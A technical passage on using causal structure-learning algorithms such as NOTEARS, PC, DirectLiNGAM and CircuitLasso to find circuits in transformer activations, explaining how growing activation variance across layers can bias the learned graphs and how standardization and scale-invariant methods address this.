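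| Operation | Early layer | Variance | Late layer | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 5 | 1 | 7, 21 | 49 |
| Divide by the layer's average norm | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.35, 1.05 | 0.12 |
| LayerNorm on each vector (γ = 1, β = 0) | 1.4, 1 | 0.04 | 1.4, 1.4 | 0 |
| Standardize across prompts | 1, −1 | 1 | −1, 1 | 1 |

Dividing by the average norm only changes the units of each layer. It would equalise the variances if every variable's standard deviation grew exactly as fast as the average norm, but here the late variance is still 12 times the early one. LayerNorm makes the late variance smaller than the early one in this example, because the late vector differs between the two prompts only in length, which LayerNorm removes.

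A variable that is the same on every prompt, such as anything recorded at an identical first token, can't be standardized because its standard deviation is zero, so the researcher has to leave it out. Standardizing also magnifies the small fluctuations of a head that hardly varies until they count as much as any other head's.

### What standardizing does to the learned graph

With equal variances, an arrow between two variables reduces the squared error by ρ² whichever way it points, so NOTEARS's loss favors neither direction. If a variable has only one parent, the weight of its arrow equals their correlation, so the usual cutoff of 0.3 corresponds to the same correlation for every pair of layers. With 4.5% growth per layer and 40 prompts, two unrelated variables 30 layers apart would often get an arrow by chance without standardization. With it, they get one only if their correlation reaches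 0.3, which happens about 6% of the time.

On the time-series benchmark in *Composable Causality*, standardizing lowered varsortability to exactly 0.5 and reduced the F1 score of DYNOTEARS from 0.99 to 0.82. A regression in random order scored 0.79, so most of DYNOTEARS's advantage over it had come from variance. Retuning DYNOTEARS for the standardized data recovered less than 0.01. The scores stayed high because the variance shortcut could affect only one to three of the four to eight arrows in each graph. In one setting, F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.44.

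### How correlations can reveal the order

In the chain A→B→C with variances 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 0.71 between A and B and 0.82 between B and C. Each variable after A is the previous one plus new noise of variance 1, so the new noise makes up a smaller share of each successive variable's variance. Standardizing changes neither the correlations nor these shares.

In their 2021 paper, Reisach and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule for orienting a chain when we know which variables are neighbours but not which end comes first. The rule chooses the direction in which the correlations between neighbours tend to rise. On standardized data from simulated chains, it was right this often:

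| Size of the weights | 3 variables | 5 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 73% | 87% | 97% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 62% | 69% | 71% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 56% | 57% | 56% |

The rule works well only when effects are strong, because noise then becomes a small share of the total quickly.

Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, extended the idea from chains to any graph. For each variable, they calculate how much of its variance all the other variables together can explain:

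$$R_t^2 = 1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(X_t-\mathbb{E}[X_t\mid \text{all other variables}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_t)}$$

R²-sortability is varsortability computed with R² instead of variance. A value of 1 means that R² rises along every directed path, and 0.5 means that R² carries no information about the order. Changing a variable's units doesn't change its R², so standardizing can't remove the pattern.

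R² tends to rise along the causal order because a variable's variance is the sum of its causes' contribution and its own noise. If the variance grows along that order while the noise stays about the same size, the causes account for a growing share. We can't calculate that share without knowing the causes, but R² is an upper bound on it and can be calculated without the graph. R² is an imperfect substitute because a variable's effects also help to predict it. In the chain above, R² is 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.67 for C. B scores higher than C because it has a neighbour on each side, so R²-sortability is ⅔ instead of 1.

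The corresponding algorithm, R²-SortnRegress, works like sortnregress but sorts the variables by R², which it estimates by regressing each variable on all the others. Reisach and colleagues tested it on standardized data from 1,000 simulated models, each with 20 variables and 40 arrows. In graphs where all pairs were equally likely to be linked, it beat a random order when R²-sortability was above 0.5. When R²-sortability was close to 1, it beat the PC algorithm and matched or beat a greedy search called FGES. In scale-free graphs, it beat both PC and FGES at all but the lowest values of R²-sortability.

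High R²-sortability was less useful on real data. The protein measurements have an R²-sortability of 0.82, far above their varsortability, but R²-SortnRegress had an average SHD of 14.4, compared with 16.2 for a random order, 11.4 for PC and 17 for an empty graph. As in the Causal Chamber data, knowing something about the order didn't make the arrows easy to find.

In the 2023 paper, Reisach and colleagues also proved that R² approaches 1 at the end of a long chain if the average logarithm of the weights' absolute values is positive. Weights between 0.5 and 2 meet this condition. In the simple model of the residual stream, each layer receives all of the previous one, so the weights are 1 and their logarithm is zero. The theorem doesn't cover this case, but we can calculate R² directly.

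### Two standardized streams

Suppose each layer adds an independent update with variance 1 to one coordinate of the stream, starting from zero. The variance after layer *l* is then *l*. If we know the values at layers *l* − 1 and *l* + 1, the remaining variance at layer *l* is ½, however deep the layer is. For every layer before the last, therefore,

$$R_l^2 = 1-\frac{1/2}{l}=1-\frac{1}{2l}$$

The last layer, *L*, has only one neighbour, so its R² is 1 − 1/*L*. In a 12-layer model, R² rises from 0.5 at layer 1 to 0.95 at layer 11, then drops to 0.92 at layer 12. Sorting by R² therefore misplaces only the last layer, and R²-sortability is 11/12, or about 0.92. With *L* layers, R²-sortability is 1 − 1/*L*, so standardizing hides the order even less well in deeper models, at least with unlimited data. With few prompts, sampling noise would often swap neighbouring late layers, because their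 R² values are nearly equal.

Suppose instead that the standard deviation grows by 4.5% per layer. The squared correlation between neighbouring layers is about 0.916 at every depth. After standardization, each layer is 0.957 times the previous one plus fresh noise of constant variance, and the same equation holds if we read the layers backwards. R² is 0.956 for every middle layer and 0.916 for both end layers, so R²-sortability is exactly 0.5. A method that uses only correlations could work out which layers are neighbours, but it could not tell the first layer from the last.

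The general rule, if the updates are independent, is that the squared correlation between neighbouring layers equals the earlier layer's variance divided by the later one's. Correlations therefore rise with depth when percentage growth slows down and fall when it speeds up:

| Growth in variance | Correlation between neighbours | R²-sortability, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount at every layer | Rises from 0.71 to 0.96 | 0.92 |
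| Same percentage at every layer | Constant | 0.5 |
| Rising percentage | Falls | At most 0.15 |

A value near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because a researcher could sort by decreasing R² instead. GPT-2 Small might be an example, since its norm grows faster than exponentially, though its variance across prompts may not follow the norm. Peri-LN models, whose variance grows roughly linearly, are closer to the first row. Their scale grows less than that of pre-LN models, but standardizing might hide their layer order less well.

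### Which case is closer to real models?

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, measured the relevant correlations in Llama 3.1 8B, a pre-LN model with 32 layers. They ran 1,000 short Wikipedia passages through it. Before each attention step and each MLP step, they recorded all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream at the last token. For each coordinate, they calculated the correlation across passages between one recording point and the next.

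The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth for most coordinates. They were consistently higher across attention steps than across MLP steps, but rose in both. This pattern is closer to the case in which the order can still be recovered from standardized data.

Correlations can rise even if percentage growth doesn't slow down, because later updates might be better aligned with the stream. If part of each update is proportional to what is already in the stream, that part increases the variance without lowering the correlation. For standardized data, the correlations matter more than the growth rate, so measuring them is more useful here than the norm curves.

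The evidence still comes from only one model, and Fernando and Guitchounts didn't calculate R²-sortability. Their passages end in different tokens, whereas the prompts in a circuit study often share a template. If all the prompts end in the same word, attention in a few layers may bring in most of what varies between prompts, so the correlations could be low at those layers and high elsewhere.

We also can't assume the result holds for heads, because a head's R² depends on which other heads are in the graph. Several Name Movers that copy the same name should predict one another well, which would give them a high R² late in the IOI circuit. But an early head could also have a high R² if many later heads read its output.

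### Standardizing during the computation

Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, proposed a way to generate simulated data without these patterns. In their internally standardized model, or iSCM, each variable is standardized before its children use it:

$$x_i = f_i(\tilde{x}_{\text{parents}},\varepsilon_i),\qquad \tilde{x}_i=\frac{x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)}}$$

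Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the variable's noise and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the value the researcher observes. In a chain with weights and noise variances of 1, every variable receives an input of variance 1 and adds noise of variance 1. The correlation between neighbours is therefore 0.71 at every step, whereas in an ordinary chain it rises from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.87. Ormaniec and colleagues proved that in a linear iSCM with bounded weights and a bounded number of parents per variable, noise accounts for at least a fixed share of each variable's variance, however large the graph is. In their main simulations, R²-sortability was close to 0.5.

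A transformer also rescales values during its computation, so it is tempting to think that LayerNorm already does this job. The definitions suggest that the resemblance is limited:

| | What it rescales | Spread it divides by | Where the rescaled value goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| iSCM | Each variable separately | Across the data set | To all the variable's children |
| Post-LN | The whole stream vector | Across the vector's entries | To the next layer and along the stream |
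| Pre-LN | A copy of the stream vector | Across the vector's entries | Only to the layer that reads it |

A post-LN model is the closer match because the variance of its residual stream can't grow without limit. If every layer's output has the same size relative to the stream, the correlations between neighbouring layers should stay roughly constant.

In a pre-LN model, the stream's coordinates can accumulate variance much as variables do in an ordinary chain. LayerNorm also preserves the relative sizes of the signals a layer reads. If two earlier heads write signals with standard deviations of 1 and 3, an iSCM would make them equal before a later head combined them. LayerNorm divides their sum by a single number, so one remains three times as large as the other. Ormaniec and colleagues compare their method to batch normalization, which is a better analogy than LayerNorm because it standardizes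 each unit across a batch of examples.

An iSCM is a method for generating simulated data, so researchers can't apply it to activations they have already recorded. Adding its standardization step to a trained transformer would change the model they want to study.

### Is a pattern in R² an artefact?

Internal standardization doesn't remove every pattern. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) found that iSCM data have mild reverse R²-sortability, meaning R² tends to fall along the causal order. The effect is stronger in dense graphs, but Ormaniec and colleagues used sparse ones in their main tests. The 2025 paper proposes another sampling method, in which the distribution of a variable's weights and noise depends only on how many parents it has, apart from a final rescaling. This method gave neutral varsortability on average, but the mild reverse R² pattern remained.

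The paper argues that we should expect this pattern in real data. A child's own noise limits how well we can predict it, but several children can act as independent measurements of their parent. Suppose an early head has variance 1, and four later heads each copy it and add independent noise of variance 1. Each later head's R² is 0.5, while the early head's is 0.8. With more copies, the early head's R² would approach 1.

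By contrast, the paper calls varsortability unphysical because the number of ancestors in a graph is a modelling choice. If we drop A from the chain A→B→C, B still has variance 2, although it now has no ancestors. Researchers can nearly always add or remove earlier causes, so variance shouldn't systematically track a variable's position in the graph. This argument is weaker for a transformer, which starts at the embedding and has a fixed number of layers before each component, so the variance that accumulates over those layers is a real property of the model.

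Kugler and colleagues doubt that any benchmark can be free of exploitable patterns. They point out that internal standardization restricts the weights to a smaller range, where real dependencies are more likely to be too weak to detect, so removing one artefact "installs another". The 2025 paper's test results for an earlier proposal fit this view. That proposal gives each variable's noise the same share of the variance as its parents' influence. This removes the tendency towards varsortability but produces reverse R²-sortability as strong as the usual forward pattern.

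### What a failed match means after standardizing

Suppose a published circuit matches the graph learned from raw activations but not the one learned from standardized activations. This suggests the original match depended on variance. The mismatch doesn't show the circuit is wrong, because NOTEARS can fail to recover a correct circuit from standardized data, even with unlimited prompts.

For a three-component chain, the forward chain, the reversed chain and the fork from the middle component all have the same squared error after standardization. A solver that chose among them at random would return the right graph a third of the time.

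The result can be worse when two components feed a third. Suppose A and C are independent with variance 1, and B = A + C + noise of variance 1. On the raw data, the true graph has an error of 3, and a graph with the arrows A→B, B→C and A→C has an error of 3.5. After standardization, B's variance falls from 3 to 1 and the errors become

$$\text{true graph: } 1+1+\tfrac13\approx 2.33$$

$$\text{wrong graph: } 1+\tfrac23+\tfrac12\approx 2.17$$

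NOTEARS with a small penalty would therefore reverse one correct arrow and add a false one. Least squares assumes that the three noise variances are equal, as they were before standardization, but standardizing leaves B's noise variance at a third of the others.

Ormaniec and colleagues tested the effect of unequal noise variances alone. They simulated 100-variable systems with a varsortability of about 0.99 and gave them the noise variances of either standardized data or iSCM data. Standardizing after the simulation makes the noise variances far more unequal than an iSCM does. NOTEARS performed worse with the more unequal variances, although varsortability was equally high. Part of the collapse after standardization therefore seems to come from unequal noise variances.

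Transformers may not have equal noise variance across layers even before standardizing. In the stream with constant percentage growth, the updates get larger with depth, and standardizing gives every layer after the first the same noise variance. In the stream with equal updates, standardizing makes the noise variances unequal, and the largest becomes 12 times the smallest in a 12-layer model. Without knowing which case applies, a researcher can't tell whether a failed match reflects a wrong circuit or a loss function that no longer suits the data.

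## Do scale-invariant algorithms solve it?

Scale-invariant algorithms solve only part of the problem. An algorithm is scale-invariant if multiplying any variable by a positive constant leaves the learned graph unchanged, so growing activation scale can't affect the direction of the graph's arrows. But these algorithms rely on other assumptions, which transformer activations often violate, and several can't orient any of the arrows in a simple chain.

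### Multiplying noise variances instead of adding them

NOTEARS depends on scale because it adds up errors measured in different units. A Gaussian likelihood that gives every variable its own noise variance avoids this. The fit of a graph then depends on the product of the noise variances. Doubling every value of one variable quadruples this product for every graph, so the ranking of the graphs stays the same.

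In the earlier two-variable example, B equals A plus independent noise, and both A and the noise have variance 1:

| Data | Graph | Noise variances | Sum | Product | Weight of the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A→B | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Original | B→A | 2, ½ | 2.5 | 1 | ½ |
| Readings of A doubled | A→B | 4, 1 | 5 | 4 | ½ |
| Readings of A doubled | B→A | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The sum, which NOTEARS uses, favours a different graph after the change of units. The product is the same for both graphs before and after the change, as it should be, because Gaussian data cannot distinguish them. The three-variable chain and its reversal also have equal products, since 1 × 1 × 1 and 3 × ⅔ × ½ both equal 1.

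### PC and FGES

The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the pair is independent given some set of other variables. If A and C are unlinked, both are linked to B, and B was not in the set that separated them, PC then draws the collider A→B←C. Further rules orient any link whose other direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

For linear Gaussian data, PC usually tests independence with partial correlations, which measure the correlation left between two variables after predicting both from the conditioning set. Changing a variable's units doesn't affect them. In the chain A→B→C with variances 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between A and C is 0.58, but their partial correlation given B is zero. PC therefore removes the A–C link and returns A–B–C with no directions.

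FGES is a fast version of greedy equivalence search (GES), which searches over Markov equivalence classes. GES repeatedly adds the link that most improves the score until no addition helps, then removes links in the same way. Its usual score, BIC, combines the likelihood with a penalty on the number of arrows. This penalty ignores the size of the weights, so units don't matter. With unlimited data, PC and GES both find the correct equivalence class if faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes.

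Tests confirm the invariance. In simulations from *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026), standardizing the data reduced average varsortability from 0.96 to 0.52 but did not change the results of PC and GES. On the raw data, however, the continuous methods and a version of sortnregress did better than both, so ignoring scale hurts performance when scale is informative. *Composable Causality* found that standardizing had no effect on three scale-invariant time-series methods, one of them from the LiNGAM family discussed below.

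PC and FGES may determine the direction of few edges in a circuit. The main path of the IOI circuit is a chain from Duplicate Token Heads through S-Inhibition Heads to Name Movers. Two Duplicate Token Heads that feed one S-Inhibition Head could reveal a direction, but only if the graph has no edge between them. Both respond to the same repeated name, so they are probably correlated, and PC would then keep an edge between them.

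### DirectLiNGAM

If the noise isn't Gaussian, we can find an arrow's direction from data without using the data's scale. Suppose A is a coin flip worth 1 or −1, the noise is another independent flip with the same values, and B is their sum. If we predict B from A, the error is the noise, which is independent of A. If we predict A from B, the best linear prediction is ½B. The error is then 0 when B is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when B is 0. This error is uncorrelated with B but still depends on it, so the arrow must run from A to B.

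*DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi et al., 2011) turned this idea into an algorithm. It finds the variable that is most nearly independent of the errors left after using that variable to predict each of the others. It puts that variable first, subtracts its effect from the rest and repeats. With unlimited data, it finds the correct order if effects are linear and the noise terms are continuous, non-Gaussian, independent and of nonzero variance. It doesn't require faithfulness.

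An older version, ICA-LiNGAM, isn't scale-invariant. Shimizu and colleagues warn that it can return a wrong order in samples of practical size, especially when the variables' scales differ widely. This could easily happen with raw activations from a deep model.

Some newer methods for non-Gaussian data also depend on scale. *Learning Non-Gaussian SEMs with Conditional Risk* (Shah, Birmpa and Morrison, 2026) uses the known shape of the noise distribution to recover graphs, and did so more accurately than LiNGAM methods in simulations. But its main analysis assumes that every variable's noise has the same distribution, including the same scale. A residual stream whose updates grow with depth would violate that assumption.

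DirectLiNGAM's main advantage over PC is that it recovers a complete order. This is less useful for a transformer, whose architecture already gives the order of the layers.

### An invariant score can still give a scale-dependent result

GOLEM-NV, the version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise variances, minimises

$$\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{d}\log\lVert \mathbf{X}_j-\mathbf{X}W_j\rVert^2-\log|\det(I-W)|+\lambda_1\lVert W\rVert_1+\lambda_2h(W)$$

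where $\mathbf{X}_j$ is the data for variable *j*, $W_j$ holds the weights of the arrows into it, and $h(W)$ penalises cycles. If *W* has no cycles, the determinant term is zero and the first term is the scale-invariant likelihood.

Even so, GOLEM-NV can perform very badly. Ng and colleagues tested it on graphs with 50 variables and about 50 arrows. Average varsortability was 0.97, and each data set had a million samples. They compared the equivalence classes of the learned and true graphs:

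| Method | Average SHD |
|---|---|
| GOLEM-NV, starting from an empty graph | 120.3 |
| No arrows at all | 50 |
| PC | 1.6 |
| FGES | 0.6 |

Ng and colleagues attribute this to a non-convex loss with many local minima, where the solver can stop far from the best graph. When they started GOLEM-NV from the FGES solution, it performed about as well as FGES, both before and after standardization. Replacing the solver or the cycle penalty didn't fix the problem. With a larger noise ratio and a million samples, the continuous methods they tried still had an SHD above 70, which is worse than that of an empty graph.

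The choice of units can affect where the solver stops. At the empty graph, the gradient of the likelihood for an arrow is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the arrow's target. In the first table's original data, the gradient is ½ for A→B and 1 for B→A, so plain gradient descent initially favours B→A. If we double the readings of A, it initially favours A→B. The two graphs have equal likelihood with either scaling, but in a larger problem the different first steps could lead to different local minima.

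The optimizer's starting point can also reintroduce the influence of variance. GOLEM's developers initialized GOLEM-NV with the solution from the equal-variance version, which depends on scale. A researcher who does the same with raw activations could get a graph that reflects layer order, even though the likelihood is scale-invariant.

The L1 penalty also depends on scale, because it adds up the absolute values of the weights. In the first table, the two graphs have the same likelihood, so the penalty favours the one with the smaller weight. For any two variables, this favours the arrow into the variable with less variance, the opposite of what NOTEARS does. So if variance grows with depth, the best-scoring arrow between two correlated components runs from the later layer to the earlier one.

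The L1 penalty can also favour graphs with too many arrows. *Revisiting Differentiable Structure Learning* (Jin, Ng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a correct graph with two arrows has a total weight of 1.5, while an incorrect graph with three arrows produces the same covariances with a total weight of 0.8. In 1,000 simulations, the true graphs had eight arrows on average, while the graphs that reproduced their covariances with the smallest total weight had almost 23.

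### A penalty that counts arrows

Deng, Bello and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning*, combined the likelihood with a penalty that stops growing once a weight reaches a small size δ:

$$p(w)=\begin{cases}\lambda\left(|w|-\dfrac{w^2}{2\delta}\right)&\text{if }|w|<\delta\\[2mm]\lambda\delta/2&\text{if }|w|\ge\delta\end{cases}$$

If δ is small enough, every weight that matters costs the same, so the penalty effectively counts arrows.

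Deng and colleagues proved that standardizing the data does not change which graphs score best, at any sample size, if λ and δ are small enough. With more data, the best-scoring graphs become the graphs with the fewest arrows that can produce the observed distribution. If faithfulness also holds, they form the true Markov equivalence class.

The invariance theorem assumes a linear model with independent Gaussian noise and an invertible covariance matrix. The sample covariance matrix isn't invertible when there are more components than prompts, as in a graph of 156 components learned from 40 prompts. Some noise variances can then approach zero, so their logarithms have no lower limit.

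The theorem also applies only if the solver finds the global optimum. In tests on ten-variable graphs, standardizing the data made no real difference to the new method's results, but on 50-variable graphs it made them slightly worse. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimization.

Later work has improved the optimisation or extended the theory:

- Jin and colleagues also penalise the number of arrows, but they first estimate which pairs could be linked and search only among those. Their method performed consistently before and after standardization.
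- Berrevoets (2025), in *Differentiable Causal Structure Learning with Identifiability by NOTIME*, penalises dependence between the errors. With unlimited data, normalising the variables doesn't change the result, and the true graph is identifiable under LiNGAM's assumptions.
- *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* proves guarantees for finite samples beyond Gaussian models.
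- *Differentiable Structure Learning for Cyclic Linear Gaussian Models with Latent Confounders* (2026) allows for hidden common causes, but its proof again concerns global optima.

### When one variable is an exact sum

Let U be one coordinate of the residual stream before a layer, V the same coordinate of the layer's output, and S the coordinate afterwards, so S = U + V exactly. A later head reads S, and its node variable is D = S + noise. Suppose U, V and the noise are independent with variance 1. The true graph is U→S←V and S→D, and the correlation between S and D is 0.82.

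PC makes the following decisions, even with unlimited data:

1. U and V are independent, so it removes their link.
2. Once S is known, neither U nor V helps to predict D, so it removes the links U–D and V–D.
3. Once U and V are known, S is constant and can't help to predict D. PC therefore removes the link S–D.

The first two decisions are correct, but the third removes a true connection and leaves D isolated. Rescaling the variables makes no difference. S and D are independent given U and V, so the test result is correct. The mistake is inferring from it that S and D have no direct connection, because that inference is valid only under faithfulness. The partial correlation is zero divided by zero, so in software the result may depend on rounding error.

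A sum can cause trouble even when it is only approximate. Suppose S also contains a small unrecorded term with variance 0.01. The partial correlation between S and D given U and V is then about 0.1. Mechanistic Validity plans to run PC on 40 prompts with a significance level of 0.01. If the data are Gaussian, the test would detect the connection only about 2% of the time with those settings. It would need about 670 prompts to detect it half the time.

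DirectLiNGAM has a different problem with the exact sum, because the remainders of V and S are identical after it subtracts the effect of U. It can't determine which comes first, so it may infer that S, the stream after the layer, causes V, the layer's output. FGES and GOLEM-NV have to take the logarithm of a noise variance of zero, which is undefined.

Researchers can avoid exact sums by choosing variables carefully. A graph with one number for each of a few heads usually won't contain an exact sum, but a graph with both a layer's heads and their combined output might. Projecting every component and the final stream onto the same name direction also produces an exact sum if the graph includes every term.

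### Algorithms for deterministic relations

*On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) shows that an exhaustive search for the best-scoring graph can handle many exact relations. The search finds the correct equivalence class if every other class that fits the data has more arrows. The example above meets this condition, because the true graph has three arrows and connecting D to U and V instead would require four.

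Exhaustive search is too slow for large graphs, so the paper proposes DGES. DGES first finds groups of variables in which one is an exact function of the others, then runs a modified GES, and finally searches exhaustively around those groups. It also adds a small constant to the noise variance so that its logarithm stays finite.

DGES can identify the connections between such a group and an outside variable only if that variable has fewer parents in the group than the group's size minus one. The group {U, V, S} has three members, so D can have at most one parent there. If D depended on both S and U, the data would fit equally well with U and V as its parents instead. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee doesn't cover the arrows within a group. Consecutive layers of the stream make this harder because their sums share variables.

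Near-exact sums can still cause errors. By default, the causal-learn library treats a relation as exact only if an eigenvalue ratio is below one in a million, so the sum with a missing term of variance 0.01 wouldn't qualify. DGES also assumes no hidden common causes.

Interventions could resolve some of these ambiguities. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) notes that a deterministic variable's parents can replace it in any conditional distribution, and that only an intervention can separate it from them. In a transformer, a researcher can change S while holding U and V fixed and see whether D changes.

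### The prompt as a common cause

The prompt affects every component's activation, so a graph that omits the prompt leaves out a common cause of all its variables. PC, FGES, DirectLiNGAM and GOLEM-NV all assume that no common cause is left out.

Adding the whole prompt as a variable doesn't help, because every activation is constant once the prompt is known. The components are then independent of one another, so PC would remove every link between them, including the real ones. A researcher could add only a few features of the prompt, such as the order of the names, but any omitted feature could still lead PC to link two unconnected heads.

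Omitted components can act as common causes too. If an omitted head instead passes information from one recorded head to another, a link between those two heads is correct only if it is read as an indirect effect rather than a direct path.

Some algorithms allow for hidden common causes. The best known, FCI, returns a graph that leaves some directions undetermined (*From Statistical to Causal Learning*, 2022). But it still assumes faithfulness, and a transformer has so many shared influences that FCI might leave most links ambiguous.

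In the earlier example, two unconnected heads have a correlation of 0.5, and NOTEARS draws a forward arrow between them. With enough data, PC returns an undirected link between them, whatever their variances. The link is still false, and if the researcher uses the known layer order to orient it, the result is the same arrow that NOTEARS drew.

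## Does supplying the known layer order solve it?

Supplying the layer order fixes the direction of every arrow, so variance can no longer influence it. But variance can still influence which arrows a method draws, and knowing the order doesn't help distinguish a direct connection from a shared response to the prompt.

### One regression per component

Structure learning is much easier when we know the order of the variables. In *Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Shojaie and Michailidis (2009) showed that the problem then splits into separate regressions, each predicting one variable from all those before it. They used the Lasso, which is least squares with an L1 penalty. The known order rules out cycles, so the method doesn't need a constraint against them. Each regression is also convex, so the solver can't stop in a poor local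 minimum, as GOLEM-NV often does.

CircuitLasso, the method of Yin and colleagues, applies this idea to transformers. It sorts the components by layer, with attention before MLP within each layer, and solves

$$\min_A\ \lVert \mathbf{H}-A^{\top}\mathbf{H}\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to } A \text{ being block upper triangular}$$

Here **H** has one row for each coordinate of each component's output and one column for each prompt. Block (*i*, *j*) of the matrix *A* holds the weights from component *i* to component *j*, and CircuitLasso fixes it at zero unless *i* comes before *j*. Mechanistic Validity's script reduces each component to one number, but CircuitLasso keeps every coordinate, so a block between two outputs of GPT-2 Small would hold about 590,000 weights. The CircuitLasso paper doesn't specify how it turns a block into a single arrow.

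CircuitLasso pools data from a clean set of prompts and a corrupted set with altered inputs. It averages each activation over the tokens of a prompt.

Pooling the clean and corrupted data and averaging over tokens can both affect the graph. Suppose two components are independent within each set and have variance 1, but corruption raises the mean of both by 2. In the pooled data, their correlation is 0.5. This correlation helps find components that respond to the corruption, but it isn't evidence that one feeds the other. Averaging over tokens can hide a connection that operates at one position, such as the last word of an IOI sentence, because the average also includes the variation at every other position.

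### Why the variance critique no longer applies to direction

Yin and colleagues discuss the finding that NOTEARS can recover causal order from variances. They argue that CircuitLasso has "none of the NOTEARS pathologies" that this critique targets, because the architecture supplies the order.

Supplying the layer order does prevent scale from reversing arrows between layers. In the earlier two-variable example, doubling every reading of A made NOTEARS return B→A instead of A→B. If A comes from an earlier layer than B, CircuitLasso excludes B→A, so the doubling halves the weight of A→B but can't reverse the arrow. If all the heads in a layer form one block, the layer order also rules out arrows between them.

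However, agreement with the layer order is no longer evidence for a circuit, because CircuitLasso can only return graphs that respect that order, even when it learns from random numbers. A researcher who scores the result by SHD should therefore compare it with random graphs that also respect the order. In the six-component example, suppose a method passes the five-edit rule 90% of the time when the published circuit is right. That is only about three times as often as these random graphs pass.

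### The test on known circuits

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 86 small transformers with known circuits. For each of 85 of these, Gupta and colleagues first compiled a short program into transformer weights using a compiler called Tracr. The circuit of a compiled model is known exactly, but most of its weights are zero, unlike a trained model's.

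They therefore trained a second transformer to implement each circuit. During training, they replaced a component's activation with its value from another input, did the same to the matching component in the compiled model, and penalised differences between the two outputs. They also replaced the activations of components outside the circuit and penalised any resulting error in the output. The trained models have weight distributions much closer to those of ordinary models.

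The test covered 16 of these models and one IOI model. The benchmark's IOI model is a six-layer transformer trained on a simplified version of the circuit in GPT-2 Small, although Yin and colleagues call the IOI case real.

They compared CircuitLasso with two methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the gradient at a single point, while EAP-ig averages gradients over several points. The last two columns below follow from the paper's results for the 16 models other than the IOI one, whose circuits have 53 arrows in total:

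| Method | Mean SHD, all 17 | Mean runtime | Mean SHD, 16 models | True arrows found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 2.35 | 43% |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 2.19 | 50% |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 3.08 | 33% |
| Empty graph | Not available | None | 3.31 | 0% |

A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso had a mean SHD of 2.84 over all 17 models but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

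Yin and colleagues claim that CircuitLasso is as accurate as EAP-ig and much faster. That seems fair, although CircuitLasso's mean SHD was not lower than EAP-ig's on any of the 16 models. The comparison with the empty graph is less favorable, because CircuitLasso's mean SHD on the 16 models is less than a third lower than the empty graph's.

One reason is that many of the circuits are tiny. Nine of the 16 have only two arrows, and CircuitLasso found just one of the two in seven of those. It did worse than an empty graph on three models and tied with it on two. The model in case 13 classifies a sequence of numbers as increasing, decreasing or constant, and its circuit has three arrows. CircuitLasso missed all three and drew two false ones, for an SHD of 5. Both versions of EAP also scored 5, so this failure isn't specific to regression. Under the five-edit rule, CircuitLasso would pass on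 14 of the 16 models and an empty graph would pass on 13.

Missed arrows account for 81% of CircuitLasso's errors on the 16 models, and nearly all its false arrows come from two of those models. About three quarters of the arrows it drew were correct, roughly the same share as for EAP-ig. This suggests that an arrow from a regression can be informative even though the regression never intervenes on the model.

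But the benchmark may be unusually easy for a method that uses correlations. Gupta and colleagues say their training makes components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs, though it strictly requires only that variation in these components doesn't change the output. If these components are close to constant, a regression is unlikely to connect them to anything, so it can identify much of the circuit just from which components vary.

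GPT-2 Small is different because it performs many tasks, and its heads outside the IOI circuit also vary. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the activations of some components outside the published circuit affected the output more than replacing those of some components inside it.

The choice of baselines also matters. EAP performed poorly in Gupta and colleagues' tests, possibly because the benchmark's models have very small gradients. The strongest methods in those tests were EAP-ig and ACDC, which tests connections by intervening. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Yin and colleagues didn't include ACDC in their comparison.

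### How scale can still choose the arrows

CircuitLasso rescales every predictor to length 1 before each regression and converts the coefficients back to the original units afterwards. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the target, the variable being predicted.

For one predictor *x* of length 1 and one target *y*, the solver minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert y-ax\rVert^2+\lambda|a|$$

The coefficient *a* is nonzero only if

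$$|r|\cdot\lVert y\rVert>\lambda$$

If both variables are centred, *r* is their correlation, and ‖*y*‖ is the target's standard deviation times the square root of the number of prompts. So if λ is the same for every target, the larger a target's scale, the weaker the correlation needed to produce an arrow into it.

Suppose we choose λ so that a target in the first layer needs a correlation of 0.40. The last target needs much less if its scale is 4.3 times as large, like the norm of GPT-2 Small's stream, or 8.3 times as large, as after 48 layers of 4.5% growth:

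| Scale of the target | Correlation needed | How often unrelated variables reach it, 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Almost never |
| 4.3 | 0.09 | About 11% of the time |
| 8.3 | 0.05 | About 40% of the time |

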